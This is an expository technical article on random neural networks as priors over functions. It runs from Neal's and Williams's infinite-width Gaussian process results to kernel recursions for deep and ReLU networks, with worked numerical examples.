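# Neural networks at initialisation as priors over functions

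## From random weights to a distribution over functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through successive layers of simple units to produce an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. The starting values are usually drawn at random, a step known as initialisation. Each setting of the parameters determines one function from inputs to outputs, so a random setting gives a random function. Any rule for drawing parameters therefore defines a probability distribution over functions.

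In statistics, a prior is a distribution that applies before any data arrive, so researchers study untrained networks as priors over functions. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that for very wide networks this prior can be a Gaussian process, which is well understood. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, then derived formulas for computing it. Later researchers have used the prior to choose a network's settings before training, to generate training data for other models, and to argue about which functions training is likely to find.

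### Drawing one function, then another

Take a network with one number as input, one number as output and a single hidden layer of n units between them:

f(x) = b + v₁ tanh(a₁ + u₁x) + … + vₙ tanh(aₙ + uₙx)

Here n is the width of the layer. Since tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, each hidden unit adds one smooth step to the graph of f. The weight u and the bias a together determine where the step falls, u alone determines how steep it is, and the output weight v sets its height. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 3,001 numbers to draw, and each new draw of all of them gives a different curve for f.

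*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) follows a common practice of drawing every parameter independently from a Gaussian centred on zero. Biases have variance σb². Weights have variance σw² divided by the number of units that feed into the layer, which is σw²/n for the output weights above. This division keeps the output from growing with the layer's width, because n independent terms, each with variance at most σw²/n, add up to a variance of at most σw².

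Curves drawn from the same recipe resemble one another, and changing the recipe changes the features they share. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, plotted three random functions from networks with 1,000 hidden units, first with a standard deviation of 1 for the input weights and then with a standard deviation of 5. The larger value gave visibly wigglier curves, as one would expect, since larger input weights make the hidden units' steps steeper.

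Write θ for all the parameters together. The parameter prior p(θ) is the distribution from which they come. The prior over functions is the distribution over f that results, and it assigns to any property of a function the total probability of the parameter settings that produce it:

P(f has property A) = ∫ 1[f(·; θ) has property A] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise. The property might be "f is positive at x = 0" or "f is higher at 2 than at 1". For most purposes, we only need the joint distribution of the values f(x₁), …, f(xₘ) at any finite list of inputs. For a classifier on a fixed list of inputs, a function is a table of labels, and P(f) is the long-run fraction of random draws that yield that table.

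### Why a prior on weights means little by itself

In a linear model of house prices, the coefficient on floor area is a price per square metre, so an estate agent can have an opinion about its value. The individual weights of a neural network can't be judged this way, because the effect of each depends on the other parameters. Neal wrote in a 1994 paper that the prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior over functions it implies. That prior is hard to work out by inspection because, as Williams and Rasmussen observed in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, a simple prior over weights implies a complicated one over functions.

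Part of the trouble is that many parameter settings give the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every parameter attached to one hidden unit, because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s). With three hidden units, these symmetries give 3! × 2³ = 48 parameter settings for one function, and with a hundred they give about 10¹⁸⁸. Some redundancies are continuous. If a unit's output weight is zero, its input weight and bias can take any value without changing the function.

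Swaps and sign changes multiply the count for nearly every function by the same factor, so they don't change relative probabilities. Those depend on how far the weights can move before the function changes. Wolpert's *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* makes this exact for the case where the number of weights equals the number of output values that define the function. The probability density of a function is then proportional to p(θ)/J(θ), where J, the Jacobian determinant, measures how quickly the outputs change as the weights change. Where J is small, large changes to the weights barely affect the function, so the function gets extra probability. Wolpert's examples include networks in which one hidden unit is effectively switched off or several compute the same thing.

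The most probable weights need not give the most probable function, as an example with a single weight shows. Let the output be tanh(w), with w drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable weight is 0, which gives the output 0. But the density of the output has a dip at 0 and peaks near ±0.96, because tanh flattens out there and a wide range of weights gives almost the same output. This matters for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training and can be justified as a search for the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. It matters less for a method that averages over all weight settings because, as Wolpert noted, the average function is the same whether one computes it over weights or over functions.

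### Data as reweighting

Suppose now that m training examples arrive, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed targets y if the parameters are θ. In regression, where the targets are real numbers, the usual assumption is that each target equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σε². Bayes' theorem then reweights the prior to give the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

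To predict the target y at a new input z, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter settings, each with its posterior weight. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | z, D) = ∫ p(y | z, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior as a whole assigned to the data:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

These formulas have a concrete meaning in classification with noise-free labels, where the likelihood can be set to 1 for a network that predicts every training label correctly and 0 for any other. Suppose we draw a million random networks, discard those that make a mistake on the training data, and have ten left. The estimated marginal likelihood is then ten in a million, the ten remaining networks are a sample from the posterior, and the share of them that assign a given label to a new input estimates that label's predictive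 probability. For realistic data sets, the fraction that remains is far too small for this method to work, which is why so much of the subject concerns approximations.

The likelihood depends on θ only through the network's outputs, so one can replace θ by f throughout. Williams carried out the substitution and concluded that a distribution over weights is just one valid way of specifying a prior over function values. Two quite different parameter priors that induce the same prior over functions lead to identical predictions. The substitution also makes plain what the prior contributes. If two functions f and g fit the training data equally well, their likelihoods cancel:

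P(f | D) / P(g | D) = P(f) / P(g)

Only the prior can distinguish between functions that fit the data equally well. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules, so no model can generalise (perform well on inputs outside the training data) without some built-in preference among them, known as an inductive bias.

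The marginal likelihood is also useful for comparing different models or settings on the same data. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) calls it the evidence and argues that it automatically penalises overcomplex models. The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model flexible enough to produce almost any data set can give only a little probability to each. MacKay found that the evidence correlated well with generalisation when the model suited the problem. To compute with networks, he approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around one of its peaks, which Neal criticises because the true posterior is far from Gaussian. Neal instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. This method is slow, but it is exact in the limit of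 long runs.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes are a family of priors over functions that require no approximation, at least in regression. A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and kernel specify it completely. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). For the network priors here, the mean is zero everywhere, so the kernel alone determines what shapes the functions are likely to have. The functions are smooth if K(x, x′) stays close to K(x, x) for nearby x′, because neighbouring outputs then move together, and rough if it drops off quickly.

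Prediction amounts to conditioning one large Gaussian on the part of it that has been seen. Let y be the column of training targets, let k be the column of covariances K(xᵢ, z) between the training inputs and the new input z, and let C be the m × m matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), plus σε² on the diagonal. Then f(z) has a Gaussian distribution with

predictive mean = kᵀ C⁻¹ y

predictive variance = K(z, z) − kᵀ C⁻¹ k

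and the data have the log marginal likelihood

log p(D) = −½ yᵀ C⁻¹ y − ½ log det C − (m/2) log 2π

The variance is for the function's value, and predicting a noisy new observation adds σε² to it. With standard methods, the amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of data points m, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight.

Suppose there is one training point with target 1 and noise variance 0.1, and the prior has variance 1 at both the training and test inputs and covariance 0.8 between them. The predictive mean at the test input is 0.8/1.1, about 0.73, and the variance there falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64/1.1, about 0.42. If the covariance were zero, the training point would not change the prediction at the test input.

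Bahri and colleagues describe the first term of the log marginal likelihood as accounting for the fit to the data and the second as a complexity penalty. An example with two noise-free observations shows how the terms trade off. A smooth prior gives the two outputs a correlation of 0.9, and a rough prior makes them independent, both with variance 1. If the targets are 1 and 1, the marginal likelihood is about 3.7 times higher under the smooth prior. If they are 1 and −1, it is about 3,500 times higher under the rough prior, because the smooth prior puts most of its probability on similar outputs and leaves little for outputs this different.

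Williams and Rasmussen applied the formula to a simulated robot arm, with 200 training examples. The arm's position depends on two joint angles, but the data also included a noisy copy of each angle and two inputs of pure noise. Their kernel had an adjustable number for each input that set how much a difference in that input reduced the covariance. They chose these numbers by maximising the marginal likelihood, without a separate validation set. For one of the arm's two coordinates, this gave about 0.24 to each true angle, 0.064 and 0.0007 to the noisy copies, and around 0.000002 to each of the noise inputs, so the model almost ignored the noise inputs.

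### Belief or by-product

The word "prior" has two uses in this literature, and confusing them causes real trouble. For MacKay and Neal, a prior states a belief about the task. Neal says to choose a distribution over parameters that represents what one thinks the true function might be before seeing any data. Such a prior can be criticised for being wrong about the world. Neal rejects networks with a handful of hidden units on these grounds, since the true function is seldom a sum of a few tanh curves. Williams adds that a Bayesian has no reason to choose a network's size according to how much data is available. This reasoning made infinitely wide networks a natural object of study. When Neal does not know how wiggly the function should be, he treats the scale of the input weights as unknown too and gives it a prior spanning a few orders of magnitude. He concedes that in practice, our limited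 understanding of what these models mean restricts how well anyone can match a prior to a task.

An engineer who initialises a network usually chooses the scales of the weights so that training works, without such a belief in mind. Bahri and colleagues nonetheless call the distribution of parameters at initialisation the prior, which is mathematically justified because a distribution over parameters gives a distribution over functions. Nobody holds this distribution as a belief, so it makes little sense to object that it is an implausible one. But calling it a prior does not show that it influences the trained network. Bayesian inference reweights the whole distribution using the data and averages over the result, whereas ordinary training takes one draw and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. Whether the two procedures favour the same functions is an empirical question.

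### Three questions and the evidence on them

Researchers have used four different kinds of evidence to study what the distribution over functions looks like for the architectures and scales that people use, whether it still shapes the outcome after training, and what it is useful for even if it does not.

Limit theorems describe the shape of the distribution. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), for example, states that a deep, fully connected network with independent, identically distributed parameters is equivalent to a Gaussian process at infinite width. The equivalence is exact in that limit, and it allows matrix algebra to replace sampling, but it does not specify how wide a finite network must be to approximate the limit well. In a small test with one input, Williams found that a finite network typically needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as its infinite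 counterpart, though ten were sometimes enough.

Sampling experiments don't require the infinite-width limit. Researchers can randomly initialise finite networks of any architecture and record which functions they compute. But a function with probability 10⁻²⁰ will almost certainly not appear in a million draws, and the functions that solve interesting tasks tend to be rare. Researchers therefore estimate the probabilities of these functions by extrapolation or with an approximation such as the Gaussian process.

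Only comparisons with training directly address the second question. The experimenter trains many networks from different random starts, counts how often each function results, and compares the counts with the posterior. Close agreement is good evidence for the tasks and sizes tested, which must be small for random networks to fit the data at all. Disagreement is harder to interpret when the posterior is approximated, because the approximation may be what is wrong.

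Prediction benchmarks measure how accurate Bayesian predictions from a network prior are on held-out data. A high score suggests that the prior suits the data and is a reason to use it. The score is weak evidence about ordinary training, because two methods can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

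## One hidden layer: Neal's limit and Williams's formulas

The oldest limit theorem about random networks is Neal's (1994), which concerns networks with a single hidden layer. The output of such a network is a sum of independent random terms, one from each hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms with the same distribution is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution, provided its variance is finite. To complete the argument, Neal chose the right scale for the weights and then considered several inputs at once.

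### From hidden units to a Gaussian process

Write the network as

f(x) = b + v₁h(x; u₁) + … + vₙh(x; uₙ)

where h(x; uⱼ) is the output of hidden unit j, vⱼ is its output weight, and uⱼ now stands for its bias and input weights together. The input x can have any number of components. All the parameters are independent with mean zero, and every uⱼ comes from the same distribution.

For a fixed input x, the term vⱼh(x; uⱼ) has mean zero and variance Var(vⱼ) E[h(x; u)²], because vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of uⱼ. No two hidden units share a parameter, so the n terms are independent and their variances add. With the usual scaling, Var(vⱼ) = ω²/n, the total variance is ω² E[h(x; u)²] at every width. The symbol ω² sets the scale of the output weights, which can differ from that of the input weights. The sum then becomes Gaussian as n → ∞, and adding a Gaussian bias b of variance σb² keeps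 it Gaussian.

A Gaussian process must be jointly Gaussian across inputs, which is a stronger condition than being Gaussian at each input. Suppose that each hidden unit is a step that jumps between −1 and 1, and that the output weights are Gaussian. Multiplying a zero-mean Gaussian variable by 1 or −1 doesn't change its distribution, so f(x) is exactly Gaussian at every input, even with only ten hidden units. But with ten units there is a good chance that no step falls between two neighbouring inputs, so that their outputs are identical. Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation below 1 are identical with probability zero, so this network is not a Gaussian process.

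The remedy is to apply the central limit theorem to columns of numbers. For inputs x₁, …, xₖ, hidden unit j contributes the column with entries vⱼh(x₁; uⱼ), …, vⱼh(xₖ; uⱼ). The entries of one column depend on each other, since they share the same parameters, but the columns of different units are independent. The multivariate version of the theorem therefore applies, and the outputs at the k inputs become jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are

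K(x, x′) = σb² + ω² E[h(x; u) h(x′; u)]

where the expectation is over the bias and input weights of one hidden unit. This formula for the covariance is exact at every width. Widening the network changes only the shape of the distribution, which approaches a Gaussian with the same covariances.

In the limit, the output weights matter only through their variance, so Gaussian and uniform output weights of equal variance give the same Gaussian process. The full distribution of the input weights still matters because it determines the expectation in K. The output bias is a single draw rather than a sum over hidden units, so it must be Gaussian for the limit to be a Gaussian process. Output weights with infinite variance, such as Cauchy weights, give a non-Gaussian limit. For networks with more hidden layers, one can repeat the argument layer by layer.

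### Why the size of the network need not follow the data

Neal wanted to show that a Bayesian doesn't need to limit a network's size to avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data that don't recur in new data. He later recalled that around 1990 people guarded against overfitting by using few hidden units, penalising large weights or stopping training early. Limiting the number of units makes sense when training selects the single best-fitting set of weights, because each extra unit gives the network another way to fit noise.

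Because the prior over functions converges to a limit as the network widens, going from 1,000 hidden units to 2,000 barely changes the prior or the Bayesian predictions. Without the factor of 1/n in the output-weight variance, the same step would double the variance of the hidden layer's contribution to the output, so the choice of width would be a strong assumption about how large the function's values are.

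The practical conclusion is to use as many hidden units as computing time allows, however small the data set. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal tested this on synthetic and real data and got good results on small data sets using large networks with correctly scaled priors.

Winther (2000), in *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, disagreed that size is harmless. He calculated how quickly the average error falls with more training examples when the true function is a two-layer network. With d inputs, a Gaussian process needed on the order of dˢ examples to learn features of order s, which involve products of s inputs. A finite Bayesian network could learn the task with about as many examples as it had adjustable weights. With 100 inputs and third-order features, the Gaussian process would need on the order of a million examples, while a network of ten hidden units would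 need about a thousand. Winther concluded that limiting complexity is important even in the Bayesian approach.

The two results are compatible. In Winther's comparison the true function is a finite network, so the finite model has a suitable prior and the infinite one does not. Neal's own principle is that the prior should express beliefs about the task, so a Bayesian who believed that a network with a few hidden units generated the data should use such a network. But the comparison shows that a very wide network can be a poor default, because it may avoid overfitting and still need far more data than a smaller network that suits the problem.

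### Smooth functions and Brownian ones

The type of hidden unit determines how rough the sampled functions are. To see why, consider the expected squared change in f between two inputs. The output bias cancels, and at any width the remaining terms give

E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] = ω² E[(h(x; u) − h(x′; u))²]

If h is smooth, as tanh is, a unit's output changes between two close inputs by roughly its slope times the distance between them, so the squared change is proportional to the squared distance. The sampled functions are also smooth, with a well-defined slope everywhere.

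A step unit's output differs between two inputs only if its step falls between them, and it then changes by 2, however close the inputs are. The probability of this is proportional to the distance between the inputs, so the expected squared change in f is also proportional to the distance, and the typical change is proportional to its square root. Moving the inputs 100 times closer together makes the typical change 100 times smaller with smooth units, but only 10 times smaller with step units. With step units, the ratio of typical change to distance therefore grows without bound as the inputs approach each other, so the function has no slope anywhere.

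Brownian motion, the random path of a particle jostled by molecules, has the same property. With one input, a step unit jumps only once, so it can't contribute to the change in f over two separate intervals. Changes over separate intervals are therefore uncorrelated, and in the Gaussian limit they are independent, as in Brownian motion. Neal calls the functions locally Brownian. The word "locally" is needed because the function varies faster where the steps are denser. Other choices of hidden unit and input-weight prior give what Neal calls fractional Brownian functions, for which the expected squared change grows as a different power of the distance.

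Smooth units with large input weights look like steps at a coarse enough scale. For one set of sample functions in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) used 100 hidden units and gave the hidden biases a standard deviation of 3 and the input weights one of 7. A unit with bias a and input weight u has its step at −a/u, so half of the steps lie within 3/7, or about 0.43, of the origin. The ratio of the bias standard deviation to the weight standard deviation therefore determines how far from the origin the wiggles extend. Neal then multiplied both standard deviations by five, which leaves the distribution of step locations unchanged but makes each step typically five times as steep, so the function wiggles faster over the same range.

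### Why several outputs become independent

Suppose a network predicts both temperature and rainfall at a location, using the same hidden units but separate output weights v and w. The covariance between the two outputs is a sum of terms of the form E[vⱼwⱼ] E[h(x; uⱼ)h(x′; uⱼ)]. Each term is zero because vⱼ and wⱼ are independent with mean zero.

In a finite network, the outputs are uncorrelated but not independent. If the hidden units have large values at some input, both outputs are likely to be far from zero there. As the network widens, the average squared value of the hidden units converges to its expectation, and this dependence disappears. The outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent.

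Data about rainfall then have no effect on predictions of temperature, even though the two outputs share every hidden unit. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list this usually undesirable property among the drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. Its cause is closely related to another drawback they list, that hidden units no longer represent important features of the data. Each output weight shrinks as 1/√n, so no single unit has a noticeable effect on any output.

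### From an integral over weights to one over function values

Neal proved that the limiting Gaussian process exists, but predicting with it requires a formula for K. Williams gave formulas for two kinds of hidden unit. Writing out how he replaced weights with function values shows why K is enough for prediction.

Let F be the column of function values at the training inputs X, let F* be the value at a new input z, and let y be the observed targets. Averaging over the posterior for all parameters θ gives

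p(F* | y) = (1/p(y)) ∫∫ p(y | F) δ(F* − f(z; θ)) δ(F − f(X; θ)) p(θ) dθ dF

The symbol δ denotes an infinitely narrow spike, which restricts the integral to parameter settings whose outputs equal the given values. Only the two spikes and p(θ) involve the parameters. Integrating their product over θ gives p(F*, F), the prior density of the function values themselves. Splitting this into p(F* | F) p(F) and applying Bayes' theorem to the second factor leaves

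p(F* | y) = ∫ p(F* | F) p(F | y) dF

This identity holds for a network of any width. With 1,000 hidden units, one input and 20 training examples, it replaces an integral over 3,001 parameters with one over 20 function values. This doesn't help much for a finite network, because the prior density p(F*, F) has no simple form. The density is Gaussian in the infinite-width limit, and if the noise is Gaussian too, the integral gives the standard Gaussian process formulas for the predictive mean and variance.

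The computation is exact, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits the size of the data set. With 3,000 examples, the main step takes about nine billion arithmetic operations, which a modern computer can do in about a second. With a million examples, storing the matrix C alone would take about eight terabytes. The alternative in the 1990s was to run a Markov chain over the weights of a large finite network, with no guarantee that it had run for long enough. Williams (1998), in *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks*, called it somewhat paradoxical that Bayesian prediction may be easier with infinite networks than with finite ones.

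### The arcsine kernel

The first of the two formulas applies to hidden units that use the error function,

erf(s) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˢ exp(−t²) dt

which is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, much like tanh. Let x̃ = (1, x₁, …, x_d) be the input with a 1 in front, so that the hidden unit's output is erf(uᵀx̃) and the first entry of u is its bias. If u is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, then

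E[h(x; u) h(x′; u)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) )

Multiplying by ω² and adding σb² gives the kernel of the network. Williams derived the formula by differentiating the integral with respect to an auxiliary variable, but it also has a short probabilistic derivation. If we add zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance ½ to s, the expected sign of the result, counted as 1 or −1, is erf(s). The expected product of the two error functions therefore equals the expected product of the signs of uᵀx̃ and uᵀx̃′ after independent noise is added to each. These noisy variables are jointly Gaussian with zero mean, and their correlation ρ is the fraction inside the brackets. They have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ.

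Many standard kernels are stationary, meaning that K(x, x′) depends only on x − x′, so the prior treats all regions of the input space alike. The arcsine kernel is not stationary, because the weights are centred on zero and most of the steps therefore lie near the origin. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, ω² = 1 and no output bias, the correlation between outputs is 0.66 for inputs 0 and 1, but 0.9996 for inputs 10 and 11, because very few steps fall that far out.

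Rasmussen and Williams (2006) point out in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that far from the origin, functions drawn from this prior tend to a constant on each side, as expected of a sum of S-shaped curves.

Williams showed that, for inputs with several dimensions, the expectation far from the origin is approximately 1 − 2φ/π, where φ is the angle between x and x′ in radians. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two inputs far from the origin in opposite directions lie on opposite sides of almost every unit's step, so the network's outputs at them are almost perfectly anticorrelated if there is no output bias.

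### The Gaussian-unit kernel

The other formula is for hidden units that respond most strongly near a particular point. Each unit computes exp(−|x − u|²/2σg²), a bump of width σg centred at u, and the centres are Gaussian with variance σu² in each of the d directions. Then

E[h(x; u) h(x′; u)] = (σe/σu)ᵈ exp(−|x|²/2σm²) exp(−|x − x′|²/2σs²) exp(−|x′|²/2σm²)

with 1/σe² = 2/σg² + 1/σu², σs² = 2σg² + σg⁴/σu² and σm² = 2σu² + σg².

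The middle exponential depends only on the distance between the inputs and would be stationary by itself. The other two shrink the covariance as either input moves away from the origin. Few bumps are centred far from the origin, so the function is close to zero there apart from any output bias. Ignoring that bias, predictions far from the data therefore return to zero with Gaussian units, whereas with error-function units they level off at a constant that can depend on the data.

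As the centres spread over an ever wider region, the outer exponentials tend to 1 and the kernel becomes proportional to exp(−|x − x′|²/4σg²). This is the squared exponential, a stationary kernel in common use long before it was linked to infinite networks. Spreading the centres also makes the bumps sparser, so ω² has to grow to keep the function's variance from going to zero. Williams warned that the central limit theorem no longer holds if ω² becomes infinite, so the width should go to infinity before the centres are spread out.

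### A prediction worked out by hand

Take error-function units with one input, Σ equal to the identity matrix, ω² = 1 and no output bias. For the inputs 0 and 1, the extended inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The products that the kernel needs are 1 for the first with itself, 2 for the second with itself and 1 between them. This gives

K(0, 0) = (2/π) arcsin(2/3) = 0.465

K(1, 1) = (2/π) arcsin(4/5) = 0.590

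K(0, 1) = (2/π) arcsin(2/√15) = 0.345

Before any data arrive, f(1) has mean 0 and variance 0.590. Suppose that we then observe f(0) = 1 without noise. The matrix C is now the single number K(0, 0), and the prediction at 1 has

mean = K(0, 1)/K(0, 0) = 0.744

variance = K(1, 1) − K(0, 1)²/K(0, 0) = 0.333

The observation moves the prediction about three quarters of the way to 1, but the 95% interval still runs from about −0.39 to 1.88. The calculation involves no network, but it gives the same answer as averaging over all infinitely wide networks that pass through the observed point.

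The result depends strongly on the scale of the input weights. If their standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, with the hidden biases unchanged, the mean at 1 falls to 0.22 and the variance rises to 0.85. The functions now vary so quickly that an observation at 0 carries little information about the value at 1.

### Why a random weight variance breaks the convergence

In practice, nobody knows the right value of ω², so a Bayesian would naturally give it a prior too. Williams pointed out that the limit is then no longer a Gaussian process. A single random ω² then sets the scale of all the output weights, so they are no longer independent. When one is unusually large, ω² is probably large, and so the others probably are too. The central limit theorem requires independent terms, and adding hidden units can't average out a factor they all share.

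For any fixed ω², the network tends to a Gaussian process, so when ω² is random the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with the same correlations but different overall scales. In *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021) proved this for a broad class of architectures. When ω² has an inverse-gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance, the mixture is a Student's t process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process.

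In a Gaussian process, the predictive variance does not depend on the observed targets, so in the worked example it is 0.333 at input 1 whether we observe f(0) = 1 or f(0) = 3. If ω² instead has an inverse-gamma prior with shape 2, scale 1 and mean 1, the predictive variance is 0.46 after an observation of 1 and 2.38 after an observation of 3, because the larger value is evidence that the whole function has a larger scale. Williams preferred to keep the hyperparameters fixed while integrating out the weights exactly. One can then average the predictions over the few hyperparameters with a Markov chain, which has far fewer dimensions to explore than a chain over all the weights.

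### How wide is wide enough

In a test with one input, Williams generated data from the Gaussian process for error-function units and fitted finite networks to it using Neal's Markov chain software. He usually needed hundreds of hidden units to match the limit, but sometimes only ten.

His settings may explain some of the variation. The input weights had a standard deviation of 10 and the hidden biases had a standard deviation of 2, so half of the steps lay within 0.2 of the origin. He drew the inputs from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of them were expected to fall in that region. How hard the function was to learn probably depended on how many training inputs fell there. Williams expected the necessary width to depend on the weight variances, and these settings give unusually steep steps.

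On theoretical grounds, Williams expected the distance between the finite network's prior and the Gaussian process to shrink as 1/√n, the usual rate for the central limit theorem. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved that, for Gaussian weights, the distance shrinks as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on how one measures distance. In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) proved that the distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n even when the weights are not Gaussian, provided that enough of their moments are finite. For several inputs, this result requires further conditions on the hidden units and the limiting covariances.

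Convergence can be faster at a single input. Celli obtained a rate of 1/n for Gaussian weights with several common kinds of hidden unit. A direct calculation gives the same rate for the network in the worked example. Excess kurtosis measures how much heavier a distribution's tails are than a Gaussian's. With Gaussian output weights, the excess kurtosis of f(0) is about 1.7/n, or 0.017 with a hundred hidden units.

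A network of ten units can be nearly Gaussian at each input and still approximate the Gaussian process as a whole poorly. It builds its curve from only ten steps, whereas the limiting process can vary independently in many places. Celli's bounds for several inputs also weaken as the number of inputs grows, so a width that suffices for two inputs may not suffice for a whole training set.

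## Deep networks, convolutions and attention in the infinite-width limit

Neal's proof covers one hidden layer, whose units are independent because no two share a parameter. The units in a second hidden layer all receive the outputs of the same first-layer units, so they are not independent, although they are uncorrelated, like the outputs of a finite one-layer network. The usual central limit theorem therefore doesn't apply to a sum over them.

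Conditioning on the first layer avoids the difficulty. A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum it receives before applying its nonlinear function φ. If the weights are Gaussian and we hold the first layer's outputs fixed, the second-layer pre-activations are independent Gaussian processes at any width. Their kernel is an average over the n first-layer units, so it varies between draws of the first layer. A deep random network is therefore a Gaussian process with a random kernel, and it has a Gaussian limit if that kernel converges to a fixed kernel as the layers widen. The same test works for convolutional, recurrent and attention networks.

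### The kernel recursion

For a unit i above the first hidden layer, write the pre-activation as

sᵢ(x) = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(rⱼ(x))

where r₁(x), …, rₙ(x) are the pre-activations in the layer below. Given those, the covariance between sᵢ(x) and sᵢ(x′) is

σb² + (σw²/n) Σⱼ φ(rⱼ(x)) φ(rⱼ(x′))

If the rⱼ are independent draws from a Gaussian process with kernel Kₗ₋₁, the average over j tends to an expectation as n grows. Starting from an input with d components, this gives

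K₀(x, x′) = σb² + σw² (x·x′)/d

Kₗ(x, x′) = σb² + σw² E[φ(r) φ(r′)]

where r and r′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kₗ₋₁(x, x) and Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′), and covariance Kₗ₋₁(x, x′). A network with three hidden layers has the kernel K₃. The Gaussian process with this kernel is the network's neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

Each step needs only three numbers from the layer below, so the recursion can run separately for each pair of inputs. For many choices of φ, the expectation is a two-dimensional integral with no closed form. For these cases, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* rescales all inputs to the same length, so that the integral depends on only one variance and one correlation, and then interpolates in a table of precomputed integrals. Building the kernel matrix this way usually takes less time than solving the linear equations for the predictions.

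### Letting several widths grow

The recursion assumes that the layer below is already a Gaussian process, which is generally true only in the infinite-width limit. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* therefore takes the widths to infinity one after another, starting nearest the input. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the second-layer pre-activations are independent Gaussian processes, so Neal's argument applies to them and then to each later layer in turn. An appendix gives a second derivation, for Gaussian weights, that uses conditioning and doesn't depend on the order of the limits. In this derivation, the variance of each layer's random kernel shrinks as 1/n, where n is the layer's width, so the kernel becomes fixed in the limit.

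Real networks have hidden layers of comparable size, so a limit in which they all grow together is more relevant. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved that the same Gaussian process results even if the layers grow at different rates. They had to show that each layer's remaining departure from a Gaussian does not distort the layers above in the limit. Reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the proof could use a central limit theorem for exchangeable terms, which need not be independent.

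Their theorem requires Gaussian weights and a continuous φ that grows at most linearly, as tanh and most other common choices do. It applies to any countable set of inputs, which is enough for making predictions. It doesn't cover properties such as continuity, which depend on uncountably many inputs at once.

### ReLU units and a worked example

Many modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their pre-activation if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these units the expectation has a closed form:

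Kₗ(x, x′) = σb² + (σw²/2π) √(Kₗ₋₁(x, x) Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two pre-activations in the layer below. Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul derived this arc-cosine kernel in 2009, before anyone had connected it to deep Gaussian processes. They tried to imitate a deep network by applying a kernel's feature map, which turns an input into a list of features, to its own output. Matthews and colleagues point out that this step is not legitimate, because the list can be infinitely long and need not be a valid input to the same map. The recursion that Cho and Saul reached is nevertheless correct.

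Take σw² = 2 and no biases. For x′ = x the angle is 0, and the formula gives Kₗ(x, x) = Kₗ₋₁(x, x), so the variance of the output is the same at every depth. For two inputs of equal length, each hidden layer changes the correlation from c to

(√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c) / π

Orthogonal inputs start with a correlation of 0, which the first hidden layer raises to 1/π, or about 0.318. Opposite inputs start with a correlation of −1, which the first layer raises to 0, so their correlation after each layer equals that of orthogonal inputs one layer earlier.

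| Hidden layers | Correlation, orthogonal inputs | Correlation, opposite inputs | Chance that outputs at orthogonal inputs have the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.318 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.494 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 97% |

If the sign of the output is the predicted label, a deep random ReLU network of this kind tends to give nearly every input the same label, though that label varies from draw to draw. This prior puts much of its probability on functions that are nearly constant across inputs of a given length.

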